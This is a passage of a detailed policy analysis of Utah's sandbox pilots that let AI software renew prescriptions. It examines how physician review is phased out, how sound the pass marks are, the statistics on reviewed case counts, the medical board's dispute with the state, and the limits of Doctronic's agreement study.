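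The Office's announcement gives no reason for removing butalbital, which was on the list as part of a headache medicine that also contains acetaminophen (paracetamol) and caffeine. One likely reason is that butalbital is a barbiturate, a type of sedative that can cause dependence. The state had said Doctronic's AI would not handle addictive substances.

### Is a renewal really low-risk?

Doctronic argues in its proposal that routine renewals carry lower risk and should be regulated more lightly. The Utah Medical Licensing Board disagrees. It says every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated or inadequate treatment for months or years. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave an example in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*: when a patient mentions a headache or a rash at a renewal,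 a clinician has to work out whether the drug caused it. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, also wrote to the board, expressing concern and calling for strong safeguards.

The Office replies in its memorandum that ordinary renewals often fall short of this standard. In many clinics, renewal requests go into a queue, and a covering clinician approves them with little review of each patient's recent tests or symptoms. Telehealth companies renew medicines for patients whose earlier records they usually can't see. Pharmacists in most states can supply more of a long-term medicine if they can't reach the prescriber. In Utah, a pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill of 30 days, or of the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation.

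This is a fair point against comparing the AI with an ideal doctor, but it doesn't show that renewals are safe. The memorandum concedes that national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited, and that the comparison is imperfect because an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know her. Emergency refills are also a stopgap, whereas Doctronic can renew a prescription for 90 days and then renew it again. The memorandum doesn't compare Doctronic with clinics where pharmacists or nurses renew medicines under a written protocol, which would be a closer comparison.

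The risk seems to depend mostly on the drug and on how long ago someone last checked the patient. The software follows much the same steps to renew vitamin D as to renew apixaban, but a missed warning sign matters far more with apixaban. According to the memorandum, missing information matters most in the care of long-term illness, which is the kind of care Doctronic's pilot targets.

Refusing or delaying a renewal has risks too. The memorandum cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. That figure covers people who stop for any reason, including side effects, cost and forgetfulness, so it doesn't measure how many deaths faster renewals would prevent.

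The Office considered requiring Doctronic either to obtain a patient's full medical record before renewing a prescription or to give the patient a free telehealth appointment by their second visit to the platform. It decided against this, partly because the rule would exclude people without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22% of Utah adults. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one of these options and, if they decline, record their reasons.

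Two of the memorandum's arguments for the softer rule are weak. The first is that the formulary already excludes the drugs for which a full record would matter most. But the memorandum also calls for laboratory results before Doctronic renews apixaban, and describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug also on the list. The second is that a physician reviews every renewal in the first phase. That protection ends when prior review ends, which is also when a missing record would become more dangerous.

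## The steps by which review is reduced, and who approves them

A physician who reviews every renewal can make up for much of the patient information the software lacks. How long patients keep that protection depends on the pilot, because the agreements differ in how many cases clinicians must check, how often the AI must agree with them, and what happens after a dangerous mistake.

### Phase sizes and pass marks

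The main measure is the agreement rate (officials call it concordance), the share of the AI's decisions that a reviewing clinician endorses. A pass mark is the numerical result a pilot must reach before review is reduced.

| Pilot | Prior review | Retrospective review | Sampled review | Pass marks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients; later changed to 250 prescriptions in each medication group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | None in the October 2025 agreement | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
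| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random monthly sample, size not given | Agreement above 98%, then above 99% | Utah Department of Commerce |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients, two physicians each | Next 400 patients, checked weekly | At least 10% each month | Agreement of at least 95% and no missed hard stops | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, HealthDay |
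| August AI | All renewals at first, number not given | In later phases, number not given | Not given | Not given | Holland & Knight |
| Expect Fitness | All exercise plans at first, number not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Holland & Knight |

If Legion's pass marks apply to each phase as a whole, doctors can disagree with at most four of the AI's first 250 decisions and at most nine of the next 1,000. Nolla's pass mark allows up to five disagreements in the first 100 patients, assuming one prescription each.

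An agreement rate counts every disagreement equally. A doctor who prefers a different acne cream lowers it as much as one who notices that the patient is pregnant. Nolla's second condition deals with this by blocking the advance after a single missed hard stop, whatever the agreement rate. The state's summary of Legion's terms also lists hard stops, but it doesn't make catching all of them a condition for advancing. Under those terms, Legion's AI could overlook one patient's suicidal thoughts in the first phase and still advance, which is a serious gap unless the full agreement closes it.

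HealthDay reports that one physician reviews each of Nolla's early prescriptions, but the Office and Holland & Knight say two do. A second physician could catch errors and, if the two judge each case separately, let the state measure how often doctors disagree with each other. The state needs to know this to judge whether 95% agreement with an AI is good. The Office also says Nolla's first step requires good results across "hundreds of cases", which doesn't fit a first phase of 100 patients unless many of them receive several prescriptions.

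The second phase also differs between pilots. Nolla's physicians review past prescriptions once a week, so a bad one could go unseen for about seven days. Doctronic's agreement sets no deadline for retrospective review, although state officials later told the medical board that it would happen soon after the AI issues a prescription.

### Benchmarks without pass marks

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a clinical AI tool ordinarily has to reach a numerical agreement rate before it moves to lighter monitoring, and a missed benchmark stops the advance. Doctronic's October 2025 agreement contains no such number. It only lists what the company will measure:

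- In phase one, Doctronic measures how often the AI approves eligible requests, how often physicians agree with it, and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy's system successfully.
- Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician.
- Phase three adds patient satisfaction and the time from request to pharmacy.

Several of these benchmarks have little to do with safety. A high approval rate could mean that the software recognises suitable patients well or that it is too lenient, and the agreement doesn't define what result would count as good. None of the benchmarks measures how many patients are harmed, although Doctronic must separately report any adverse health outcome it learns about.

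The wording also ends prior review after a set number of patients, regardless of the results. Read literally, it would let patient 251 get her lisinopril without prior review even if physicians had rejected half of the earlier renewals. The Office could have prevented that, since it can impose further safeguards or end the agreement. Officials have also said that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before phase two, but the Office's public description of the revised conditions still gives no threshold for passing.

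This matters because Doctronic's early results would fail the tests the state set for Legion and Nolla. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI proposed, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The Office may have a good reason to accept a lower figure for Doctronic. For example, doctors may disagree with one another about as often, as the State of Utah told the medical board. But a pass mark is much less convincing if the regulator chooses it after seeing the results.

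The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it publishes each agreement so that the public can see the standard a company has to meet, but for Doctronic the public can see only the measures. According to the Office's *Understanding Utah’s AI Sandbox*, every agreement must also state how many people can use the product. Doctronic's agreement gives patient numbers for the first two phases but sets no maximum for the third, which has the least review.

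### From 250 in total to 250 in each group

The Office has since changed the condition for leaving phase one. Originally, the whole pilot would have advanced after 250 cases. Now each medication group advances separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group.

This fixes a problem with the old rule. The first 250 patients might nearly all have been taking statins and blood-pressure tablets, and the software could then have started renewing the blood thinner apixaban on its own even though no doctor had reviewed an apixaban case.

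How much the new rule helps depends on how the Office draws the groups, which its announcement doesn't explain. Doctronic's formulary sorts the drugs into at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular, metabolic and women's health. If those are the groups, doctors would have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list could advance. But apixaban shares a class with aspirin, so 250 aspirin renewals could still carry apixaban into the next phase. (What 250 cases can prove about any drug is a separate statistical question.)

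The unit has also changed, from patients in the signed agreement to prescriptions in the new rule, so someone who takes three blood-pressure drugs can count three times. The announcement doesn't specify whether the retrospective review of 1,000 cases now applies to each group or to the pilot as a whole.

Some press reports do not distinguish between the two rules. In January 2026 Becker's Hospital Review, citing a Politico story, reported that doctors were reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. The agreement signed in October 2025 required 250 patients in total. The Office describes the per-group rule as a later change but gives no date for it, so officials may already have been describing to reporters a rule that they intended to adopt. The per-group rule is the one that now applies.

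### Who approves a step

Even after meeting its benchmarks, a pilot needs the Office's approval to move to a lower level of oversight. Holland & Knight reports this requirement for each of the three pilots announced in October 2026, and HealthDay adds that the approval must be in writing for August AI and Expect Fitness. Doctronic also needs the Office's approval to enter phase two. Changing the phases themselves requires written approval from the Office's director, who must consult the Division.

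The Division has most of its influence before an agreement is signed. It must sign each agreement, so it can refuse a pass mark that it thinks is too low. In its public explanations, the Office doesn't describe the Division as having a separate veto over each later step.

Several groups of outsiders also examine a proposal before anyone signs:

- Independent clinicians assess whether the plan is medically sound. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Contact Us* page describes these reviewers as unpaid volunteers who get about a week to assess a proposal of 20 to 50 pages.
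- The Clinical AI Advisory Network, a panel of physicians, researchers, lawyers and health leaders, reviews proposals and helps to develop standards of evidence.
- The medical board's AI working group gives feedback on risks and treatment protocols.
- Third-party evaluators approved by the Office will vet new proposals on clinical and technical grounds. The Office added this requirement for future applicants.

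These groups can push a company through several rounds of revisions, but they only advise. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy decides whether each pilot goes forward, according to its *Clinical AI Advisory Network* page. *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, The Insider's summary of a July 2026 Associated Press report, described Doctronic's overseers as five AI specialists, none of them a doctor. If that is right, the officials who decide when doctors can stop checking prescriptions depend on others for medical judgement.

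There may also be too few volunteers for the work. The Office has asked the medical board for help with about 40 new proposals, and says it particularly needs reviewers in specialties including primary care. Primary care doctors prescribe many of Doctronic's drugs.

It is less clear who gives clinical advice when review is reduced than who gives it before an agreement is signed. After launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy meets each company monthly to review the data and consider whether to change the agreement. It has also invited the medical board to look at agreement and escalation rates. But neither its published process nor its answers to the public require an outside clinician to endorse the move from advance to retrospective review. This is an odd omission, because at this step patients start to receive medicines that no doctor has individually approved.

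Outsiders may at least be able to check afterwards whether the evidence for each step to reduce review came before the step, if companies report what the Office expects. The Office expects companies to issue a public report or announcement every quarter with the pilot's current phase, the date of each step and the results that triggered it. It also expects them to disclose how often reviewers disagreed with the AI, compared with how often human reviewers disagree with each other, and to describe the disputed cases.

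The Nolla Health and Expect Fitness pilots must return immediately to full human review after a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure. Doctronic's October 2025 agreement has no automatic return to phase one, so the Office would have to order it.

### The rubric

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it scores each clinical proposal against a rubric. Its *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, which appears to be the version of the rubric for short initial proposals, lists questions but gives no points or minimum score. The questions cover the company's track record, the patients who would use the product (including vulnerable groups such as minors and pregnant women), and the laws that stand in the way. The question about evidence asks for "any evidence" that the product will work as intended, and gives published studies, testing before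 launch and FDA clearance as examples.

On reducing review, the company must set out what results it would need before moving to the next phase, and how it would return to an earlier phase if performance declined or patients suffered adverse events. It helps to ask for both before a pilot starts, because it is much easier to agree on what counts as failure before any has occurred.

But a company can answer them without meeting any fixed standard. The Office doesn't require a favourable answer to every relevant item in the rubric for full proposals. It generally accepts a concrete promise to add a safeguard later, and it will consider an explanation of why a safeguard wouldn't work for a particular product. Some flexibility is reasonable when the same office judges software for acne, depression and pelvic-floor exercises. But this flexibility also means outsiders can't use the rubric to predict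 which proposals the Office would reject, or to show that it applied the same standard to two companies.

Doctronic's proposal looks thin by current expectations. The version attached to the signed agreement is ten pages long before the formulary, while the Office now says a full proposal is typically 20 to 50 pages. Doctronic's proposal also has no pass marks and no plan for returning to an earlier phase, both of which would come up under the current questions.

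### The dispute of April 2026

In its proposal, Doctronic presented the pilot as a chance for the state medical board to learn and craft suitable policies, and promised to share the benchmark results with the board. But the board's chair, Alan Smith, learned of the launch from the news, according to The Insider's summary of the Associated Press report. Smith also said members had heard that nobody was going to ask them.

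Zachary Boyd, the Office's director, explained the safeguards at the board's March meeting, but on 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. (The Insider dates the letter to March.) The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill needs a fresh assessment and that people with medical backgrounds must review all such proposals before they take effect. It also accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override its duty to protect patients.

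Boyd and Mark Steinagel, the Division's director, refused the next day. Their reply, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), gave several reasons. Medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and the state had adopted a number of the many changes they suggested. The state had no financial interest in any company. The Office received detailed monthly reports and could modify or cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks. Above all, the pilot was still in phase one, under full prior review. Boyd and Steinagel also objected in a footnote that members should have taken this action in a public meeting.

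The argument about phase one is a good answer to the claim that patients needed protection that week, but a much weaker answer to the board's main objection, because it stops being true once the state lets Doctronic move past phase one. The point about benchmarks is weaker still, because the signed agreement contained no figures that Doctronic had to meet.

In May, Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) also called for suspension and challenged the reassurance about phase one. It warned that professionals often face institutional pressure to approve AI recommendations quickly, particularly where volumes are high. If doctors in Utah faced that pressure, their approval would offer less protection than the state assumed, and the pressure would inflate the agreement rate used to decide whether review can be reduced.

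The pilot continued, but the board gained some influence. Its working group now meets regularly with the Office and makes recommendations to the full board. In slides for the board, the State of Utah listed changes to the Doctronic pilot, including outside validation of the data the company reports and stronger requirements for electronic health records and continuity of care.

The dispute seems to have affected Nolla's pilot more than Doctronic's. HealthDay, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that Nolla was the first company to meet the licensing board before getting approval, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews. This may be the most useful concession, since the trustworthiness of an agreement rate depends on the doctors who produce it. Doctronic's agreement requires its reviewers to be licensed, but not independent of the company. The board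 still has no vote on whether either pilot advances.

### Where each pilot stands

Public accounts up to November 2026 don't show any of the five pilots moving beyond full prior review.

- Nolla Health was in its first phase when HealthDay described it in early November, a month after launch.
- August AI and Expect Fitness have 12-month agreements and must notify the state before they begin, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. In early November, Holland & Knight still described what both pilots would do in the future tense.
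- Legion Health's 12-month term runs to about mid-March 2027. The state has not publicly reported a move beyond its first 250 requests.

Doctronic's position is the least certain. The Insider reported that doctors were still checking every decision in July and that the company hoped to switch to full automation soon. Under the agreement, the initial term ended around 24 October 2026, and the Office had to grant or refuse any extension request before then.

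The Office does not appear to have announced whether it extended the agreement, and its answers to the public, as of 24 October, still left the question open. If it did, Doctronic can keep working through its medication groups under prior review. If not, the relief has ended, and the software can only prepare renewals for a licensed clinician to authorise.

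## What 250 or 1,000 reviewed cases can prove

Suppose doctors review 250 of an AI's renewals and find no dangerous mistakes. The AI may be very safe, but an AI that makes a dangerous mistake in one renewal out of 200 would also have about a 29% chance of getting through 250 renewals without one. Whether 250 clean cases are enough therefore depends on how rare dangerous mistakes need to be.

### When reviewers find nothing wrong

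Call the AI's true rate of dangerous mistakes p. Each renewal avoids a dangerous mistake with probability 1 − p, so n renewals in a row all avoid one with probability (1 − p)^n, provided that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. The higher p is, the more surprising a clean run becomes. Statisticians conventionally rule out any p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives is the 95% upper bound:

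p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 50 cases this is very close to 3/n.

| Cases with no dangerous mistake | 95% upper bound on the true rate | Dangerous mistakes per 100,000 renewals at that rate | Where Utah's pilots use this number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 2,950 | Nolla Health's first phase |
| 250 | 1.19% | 1,190 | Legion Health's first phase; each Doctronic medication group |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 300 | Second phase for Legion Health and Doctronic |

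The third column gives the highest rate that a clean run does not rule out. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the difference matters once a service grows. One of Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of Utah patients could use the system in its first year. If 20,000 patients each had one renewal, a rate of 1.19% would mean about 240 dangerous renewals.

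Even 1,000 cases without an error are a weak test for the most serious harms. To show that the AI makes a fatal mistake in fewer than one in 10,000 renewals, reviewers would need about 30,000 renewals with no fatal mistakes.

Utah already has a zero of this kind, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy received no reports of serious safety incidents in Doctronic's first three months. The office didn't publish the number of renewals in its update, so a reader can't calculate the bound. It would be 1.2% with 250 renewals and 4.9% with 60. Since doctors were still approving every renewal, it would be more useful to count the dangerous mistakes they caught. According to the update, Doctronic rated none of the reported disagreements between its AI and the doctors above "minor-to-moderate risk". That is encouraging, but a reader would also need the number of renewals to interpret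 it.

### Which cases count

A review of 250 cases provides less evidence about dangerous approvals if some of the cases are refusals, because a refused request can't show whether the AI approves drugs it shouldn't. The Utah Department of Commerce describes Legion's first phase as 250 requests, not 250 approvals. Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in its first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare. If Legion's AI did the same, 250 requests would include 180 approvals, and the upper bound on the rate of dangerous approvals would rise from 1.2% to about 1.7%. Doctronic's current rule avoids this problem by counting filled prescriptions.

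Counting prescriptions rather than patients can overstate the evidence, because several prescriptions can belong to the same patient. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately for a second prescription, and sometimes a third. If the software misses a patient's kidney disease, it may get all of her renewals wrong. Her three prescriptions therefore provide less evidence than one prescription from each of three patients.

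Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prescriptions per patient and ρ measures how strongly mistakes cluster within a patient, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Assuming two prescriptions per patient and a ρ of 0.5, 250 prescriptions would count as about 167 independent ones, and the bound would be about 1.8%.

The formula also assumes that future cases will resemble the reviewed ones, but the patient population can change. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers seven AI products that the MHRA, the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator, studied in its own sandbox. One of them, a tool for detecting cancer in tissue slides, detected about 91% of true cases (its sensitivity). Its performance varied notably from week to week, which the report attributes to shifts in the population.

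The software can change as well. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors had found some of its refusals too cautious. This might well be an improvement, but the new version would approve some cases that the old one would have refused, and the reviewed batch provides the least evidence about those cases. The state could restart the count after any change that makes approval easier. Running the new version on the old cases and having doctors check every decision that changed would take less work.

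Hard stops, the conditions that oblige the AI to hand over to a human, have the smallest denominator of all, because only patients who have such a condition count. Nolla can't advance if its AI misses a single one. But if five of the first 100 patients were pregnant or had another disqualifying condition (an assumed figure), a perfect record would mean five catches out of five, and the upper bound on the miss rate would be 45%. Nolla could get much better evidence before enrolling anyone by running the software on several hundred invented patients who should all trigger a hard stop, although invented patients may describe their conditions more clearly than real ones.

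### How a pass mark sorts good systems from bad

Reviewers will usually dispute something, so Legion and Nolla have pass marks that allow a few disagreements. Legion's first mark, above 98% agreement on 250 requests, allows at most four. Later patients depend on the AI's true agreement rate, meaning the rate over a very large number of similar cases. The mark applies only to the rate doctors observe in one batch, which can differ from the true rate by chance.

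Take an AI whose true agreement rate is 97%. Doctors would dispute 7.5 cases in an average batch of 250, and some batches would be luckier than that. The chance of exactly k disagreements is

C(250, k) × 0.03^k × 0.97^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose which k cases the doctors dispute. Adding this up for k = 0 to 4 gives 12.8%. So about one time in eight, an AI that falls short of the standard would pass.

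The same sum gives the chance of passing for the other marks and for better or worse systems:

| True agreement rate | At most 4 disagreements in 250 (Legion, first phase) | At most 9 in 1,000 (Legion, second phase) | At most 5 in 100 (Nolla) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% | over 99% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% | over 99% |
| 98% | 44% | under 1% | 98% |
| 97% | 13% | under 1% | 92% |
| 95% | under 1% | under 1% | 62% |
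| 90% | under 1% | under 1% | 6% |

A pass mark can let through a system that is worse than the state wanted, which exposes patients to more mistakes, or fail one that is good enough, which leaves patients paying for and waiting for a doctor's review they may not need. A stricter mark reduces the first error but increases the second, and only reviewing more cases can reduce both.

An AI with a true agreement rate of exactly 99% would fail Legion's second mark more than half the time, and would pass both of Legion's phases only about 41% of the time. To be fairly sure of passing, the company needs an AI that doctors agree with about 99.5% of the time, which may be more often than most doctors agree with each other.

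The larger second phase would also catch nearly every 97% system that passed the first. But in that phase, renewals would reach pharmacies before doctors reviewed them. If all 1,000 went out before the Office acted, doctors would have disputed about 30 of them.

Nolla's pass mark for agreement is much more lenient. An AI that doctors agree with only 92% of the time would have an 18% chance of meeting it. That seems tolerable for acne creams, given Nolla's separate rule on hard stops.

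Doctronic has no pass mark, but its early results can be compared with Legion's and Nolla's marks. An AI with a true agreement rate of 91% would have almost no chance of passing Legion's first mark and about a 10% chance of passing Nolla's. Fierce Healthcare also reports a more generous figure of 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors thought so. Even if that were the true rate, Doctronic would fail Legion's mark about seven times in eight.

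A confidence interval shows this uncertainty as a range of true rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated studies. If Doctronic's 91% came from 200 approvals (an assumed number), the interval would run from roughly 86% to 94%. A system that passed Legion's first mark with exactly four disagreements would have an observed agreement rate of 98.4%, but its true rate could be as low as 96.4% by the one-sided 95% standard used for the zero-event bound.

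The state could therefore apply the pass mark to the lower end of the interval, which would be much more demanding. To show with 95% confidence that true agreement was above 98%, Legion would need about 150 cases with no disagreements, or several hundred with a few.

### How pooling hides a dangerous drug

All of these calculations treat the cases as a single group. In a hypothetical pilot, one dangerous drug makes up 2% of renewals. The AI gets one in five of that drug's renewals wrong, but only one in 200 of the rest, and doctors spot every error. Overall agreement is then 99.1%, and the AI has about a 93% chance of passing Legion's first mark.

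A batch of 250 would contain only about five renewals of the dangerous drug. The AI would have a 33% chance of getting all five right, in which case the reviewers would see no sign of a problem. Over the next 100,000 renewals, the AI would get about 400 of that drug's 2,000 renewals wrong.

Doctronic's original rule had this weakness because it counted 250 patients across the whole formulary. Counting by medication group helps a lot if the dangerous drug has its own group. Doctors reviewing 250 renewals of that drug would expect to find 50 errors, too many to meet any sensible pass mark.

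It helps much less if the groups are broad. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy put apixaban in the same class as aspirin, flecainide in the same class as about 40 other medicines, and prednisone in the same class as ibuprofen and the antihistamine cetirizine.

Smaller groups take longer to reach 250 reviewed cases. If Doctronic handled 1,000 renewals a month, a drug that made up 2% of them would take 12.5 months, slightly longer than the pilot's initial 12-month term. Testing each of the roughly 190 remaining drugs separately would require about 47,500 reviews, most of them for medicines such as vitamin D that hardly justify the effort.

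Testing more groups also makes it more likely that at least one will pass or fail by chance. Suppose the Office applied Legion's first mark to nine groups, and the AI's true agreement rate was 99% in every one. All nine would pass only 36% of the time. If the true rate were 97% in every group, at least one would still pass 71% of the time. The Office would need to decide in advance what to do if, say, seven groups passed and two failed.

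A reasonable compromise would be to keep broad groups for low-risk medicines and count the risky ones individually. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed extra checks on six drugs. Counting those separately would require 1,500 reviews, 250 for each drug. Some might not reach 250 during the pilot, in which case a doctor would keep checking them.

The MHRA found that acceptable overall performance might hide poor results in particular groups, an issue raised by a tool that looks for skin cancer across different skin tones. For renewals, these groups might include patients with kidney disease or patients taking ten medicines at once. These patients could be a small minority in every medication group, so breaking down results by drug alone wouldn't expose the problem.

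### Safe compared with what?

Doctors make mistakes with renewals too, so a rule that allowed the AI no dangerous mistakes could exclude a system safer than ordinary care. The MHRA heard a similar argument about software that transcribes medical consultations. Some of its expert advisers thought the AI should make fewer than one error in 100, while clinicians acknowledged that they couldn't guarantee more than 99% accuracy themselves.

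A non-inferiority trial makes this comparison. It tests whether the AI is worse than usual care by more than a set amount, called the margin. The tester chooses the margin first, then compares renewals by the AI with those by ordinary clinics. The AI passes only if the whole confidence interval, the range of plausible values for the difference, lies below the margin.

Choosing the margin is a value judgement as well as a statistical one, because it means deciding how much extra risk patients should accept in return for a faster and cheaper renewal. The margin should presumably be much tighter for apixaban than for an antihistamine. The MHRA similarly thinks that performance thresholds should reflect clinical importance. A large enough study can make even a trivial difference statistically detectable, while a small study can miss a serious one.

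For two equal groups, the approximate number of renewals needed in each group is

n = 6.18 × 2p(1 − p) / M²

where p is the rate of harm under usual care and M is the margin. The 6.18 comes from allowing a 5% chance of passing an AI that is worse by the full margin, and an 80% chance of passing one that is exactly as safe as usual care.

This example uses a made-up rate of serious harm, one in 1,000 ordinary renewals. If the state would accept at most one extra case per 1,000, which would double the risk, the formula gives about 12,400 renewals by the AI and as many by clinics. If the state would accept only half as much extra harm, each group would need about 49,400, because halving the margin quadruples the sample. If serious harm followed only one in 10,000 ordinary renewals, ruling out a doubling would take about 124,000 renewals in each group.

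None of Utah's phases comes close to these numbers. Even with enough patients, a fair comparison would be difficult because patients who choose the AI may differ from other patients in unknown ways, as the Office acknowledges in its May memorandum. If they are healthier, the AI will look safer than it is. Randomly assigning patients to the AI or a clinic would fix this, but clinics would have to take part.

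Agreement is much easier to compare because disagreements are common. The disagreement rates that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies to publish could be used in a non-inferiority test if the Office added a margin. If doctors agree with each other 92% of the time and the state would tolerate an AI up to three percentage points worse, the same formula gives about 1,000 cases in each group, or perhaps fewer if the same doctors judged the same cases.

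The State of Utah gave no figures and no margin when it told the medical board that reviewers agree with Doctronic's AI as often as with each other. In a small sample, two rates can look alike because there is too little data to tell them apart, so the claim is hard to assess without the number of cases.

### Checking the results along the way

The Office receives data from each company every month, so it makes sense to use that data before case 250. An AI that is clearly dangerous after 40 cases should be stopped then. The risk of checking early is letting a company advance the first time its results look good.

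Suppose the state checked Legion's agreement rate after every 50 cases and let the AI advance as soon as the rate was above 98%. The AI would pass with no disagreements after 50 cases, at most one after 100, and so on up to four after 250. Because it would have five chances to pass by luck, an AI with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass at least one check about 36% of the time, compared with 13% for a single check after 250 cases.

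Repeating a failed phase has a similar effect. If a company could try again with a fresh batch of 250, the same 97% system would have a 24% chance of passing at least once in two attempts and a 34% chance in three. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy doesn't explain what a company would have to do after missing a benchmark before trying again.

Sequential tests solve this by making the required evidence depend on the results so far. The classic version is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War for inspecting military supplies. The tester first chooses a good disagreement rate and a bad one, say 1% and 3%. After each case, the tester updates a score that measures how much more likely the results so far are under the bad rate than under the good one.

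Each disagreement is three times as likely under the bad rate, so it adds ln 3, or about 1.10, to the score. Each agreement is slightly more likely under the good rate, so it subtracts about 0.02. The AI fails if the score reaches +2.94 and passes if it falls to −2.94. These limits keep the chance of failing an AI with the good rate, or passing one with the bad rate, at about 5% each.

Under this rule, an AI with no disagreements would pass after 145 cases. Each disagreement would delay the pass by about 55 cases, so with four it could pass no earlier than about case 364. Three disagreements in the first 20 cases would fail the AI immediately. On average, it would take about 290 cases to reach a decision on a good system and about 200 on a bad one. A test with a single check at the end would need about 520 cases to be as reliable.

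Drug trials more often check the results at a few planned points and require much stronger evidence to stop early. That might suit a regulator that meets each company once a month. Either method can also use separate rules for safety and success, so that one dangerous mistake halts the pilot at any time, but prior review continues for a minimum number of cases even if the early results are good.

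No sequential test appears in Doctronic's signed agreement, the Department of Commerce's summary of Legion's terms, or Holland & Knight's account of Nolla's. The summary and the account both describe a single pass mark for each phase. In its questions for short proposals, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy doesn't ask how the company chose the number of cases or how often an unsafe system would pass. A company could answer both questions with a table like the one above, and the Office could then see, before signing, how well a proposed pass mark would screen out unsafe systems.

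## What agreement with physicians shows about safety

Reviewing more cases gives a better estimate of how often doctors agree with an AI, but it can't show how often the doctors are right. Two sets of agreement figures exist for Doctronic. The company produced one from urgent-care visits before the Utah pilot began, and the other comes from the pilot's first five months of renewals.

### The 500 urgent-care visits

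*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) studied 500 consecutive telehealth visits from the first week of March 2025. All eight authors own shares in Doctronic, and two founded it.

Each patient first chatted with Doctronic's software, which wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan for tests and treatment. A clinician then saw the patient by video and wrote a separate note. The clinicians received the AI's note before the visit and could use as much of it as they liked. Another AI, OpenAI's GPT-4, then compared the two notes for each patient:

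- The top diagnosis matched in 405 cases (81%).
- At least one of the AI's four leading diagnoses matched the clinician's in 477 cases (95.4%).
- The treatment plans were compatible in 496 cases (99.2%).

GPT-4 seems to have judged treatment plans leniently. In one published example, a 41-year-old woman had a sore throat. Doctronic's software listed a virus as the most likely cause and suggested antibiotics only if a test confirmed strep. On the video call, the clinician learned that the woman's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep, which the AI's note didn't mention. The clinician decided to treat the woman for strep, and GPT-4 counted the two plans as compatible.

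The clinician's written plan in that case was mostly a remark that they had gone over the plan "from intake" with the patient. "Intake" probably means the AI's note, in which case the plans matched partly because the clinician's plan referred to the AI's. Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians who read the AI's note first may have drifted towards its conclusions.

A doctor also reviewed the 97 cases in which GPT-4 had found that the AI's top diagnosis didn't match the clinician's (two more than the 81% figure implies). The doctor preferred the AI's note in 35 cases and the clinician's in nine. In 36 cases the diagnoses were actually the same, and in 17 the doctor couldn't tell which was better. Hayat and colleagues found it impractical to hide which notes the AI had written, because their style was so uniform that a reader recognised it within a few pairs. The AI's apparent advantage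 therefore rests on the opinion of one doctor who knew which note was which.

Doctronic has described the study more favorably in its publicity. Its *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians in Real-World Test* (2025) says that the evaluators didn't know the source of each note. *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, a Doctronic page promoting the renewal service, claims that clinicians "agreed with" the AI's treatment plans in 99.2% of cases. GPT-4 inferred this agreement from the clinicians' notes, and the clinicians never gave a verdict on the AI's plans.

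Hayat and colleagues are more careful in their list of limitations. They didn't follow patients to learn who recovered, so they describe their findings as "agreement, not accuracy".

### Why urgent care says little about renewals

Doctronic gave the 99.2% figure to Utah's regulators, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and Managed Healthcare Executive reported that the study impressed the state's Department of Commerce.

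The most common conditions in the study were acute sinusitis, influenza and acute bronchitis. A clinician treating them has to diagnose the patient and choose a treatment that might help. Many of these patients would recover anyway, so a mediocre plan often does no lasting harm. In a prescription renewal, somebody else has already made the diagnosis, and the task is to check whether a drug that suited the patient last year still does.

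The answer often depends on changes that a conversation won't reveal, such as declining kidney function. For that reason, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy warned in its May memorandum against treating urgent care and long-term care as interchangeable.

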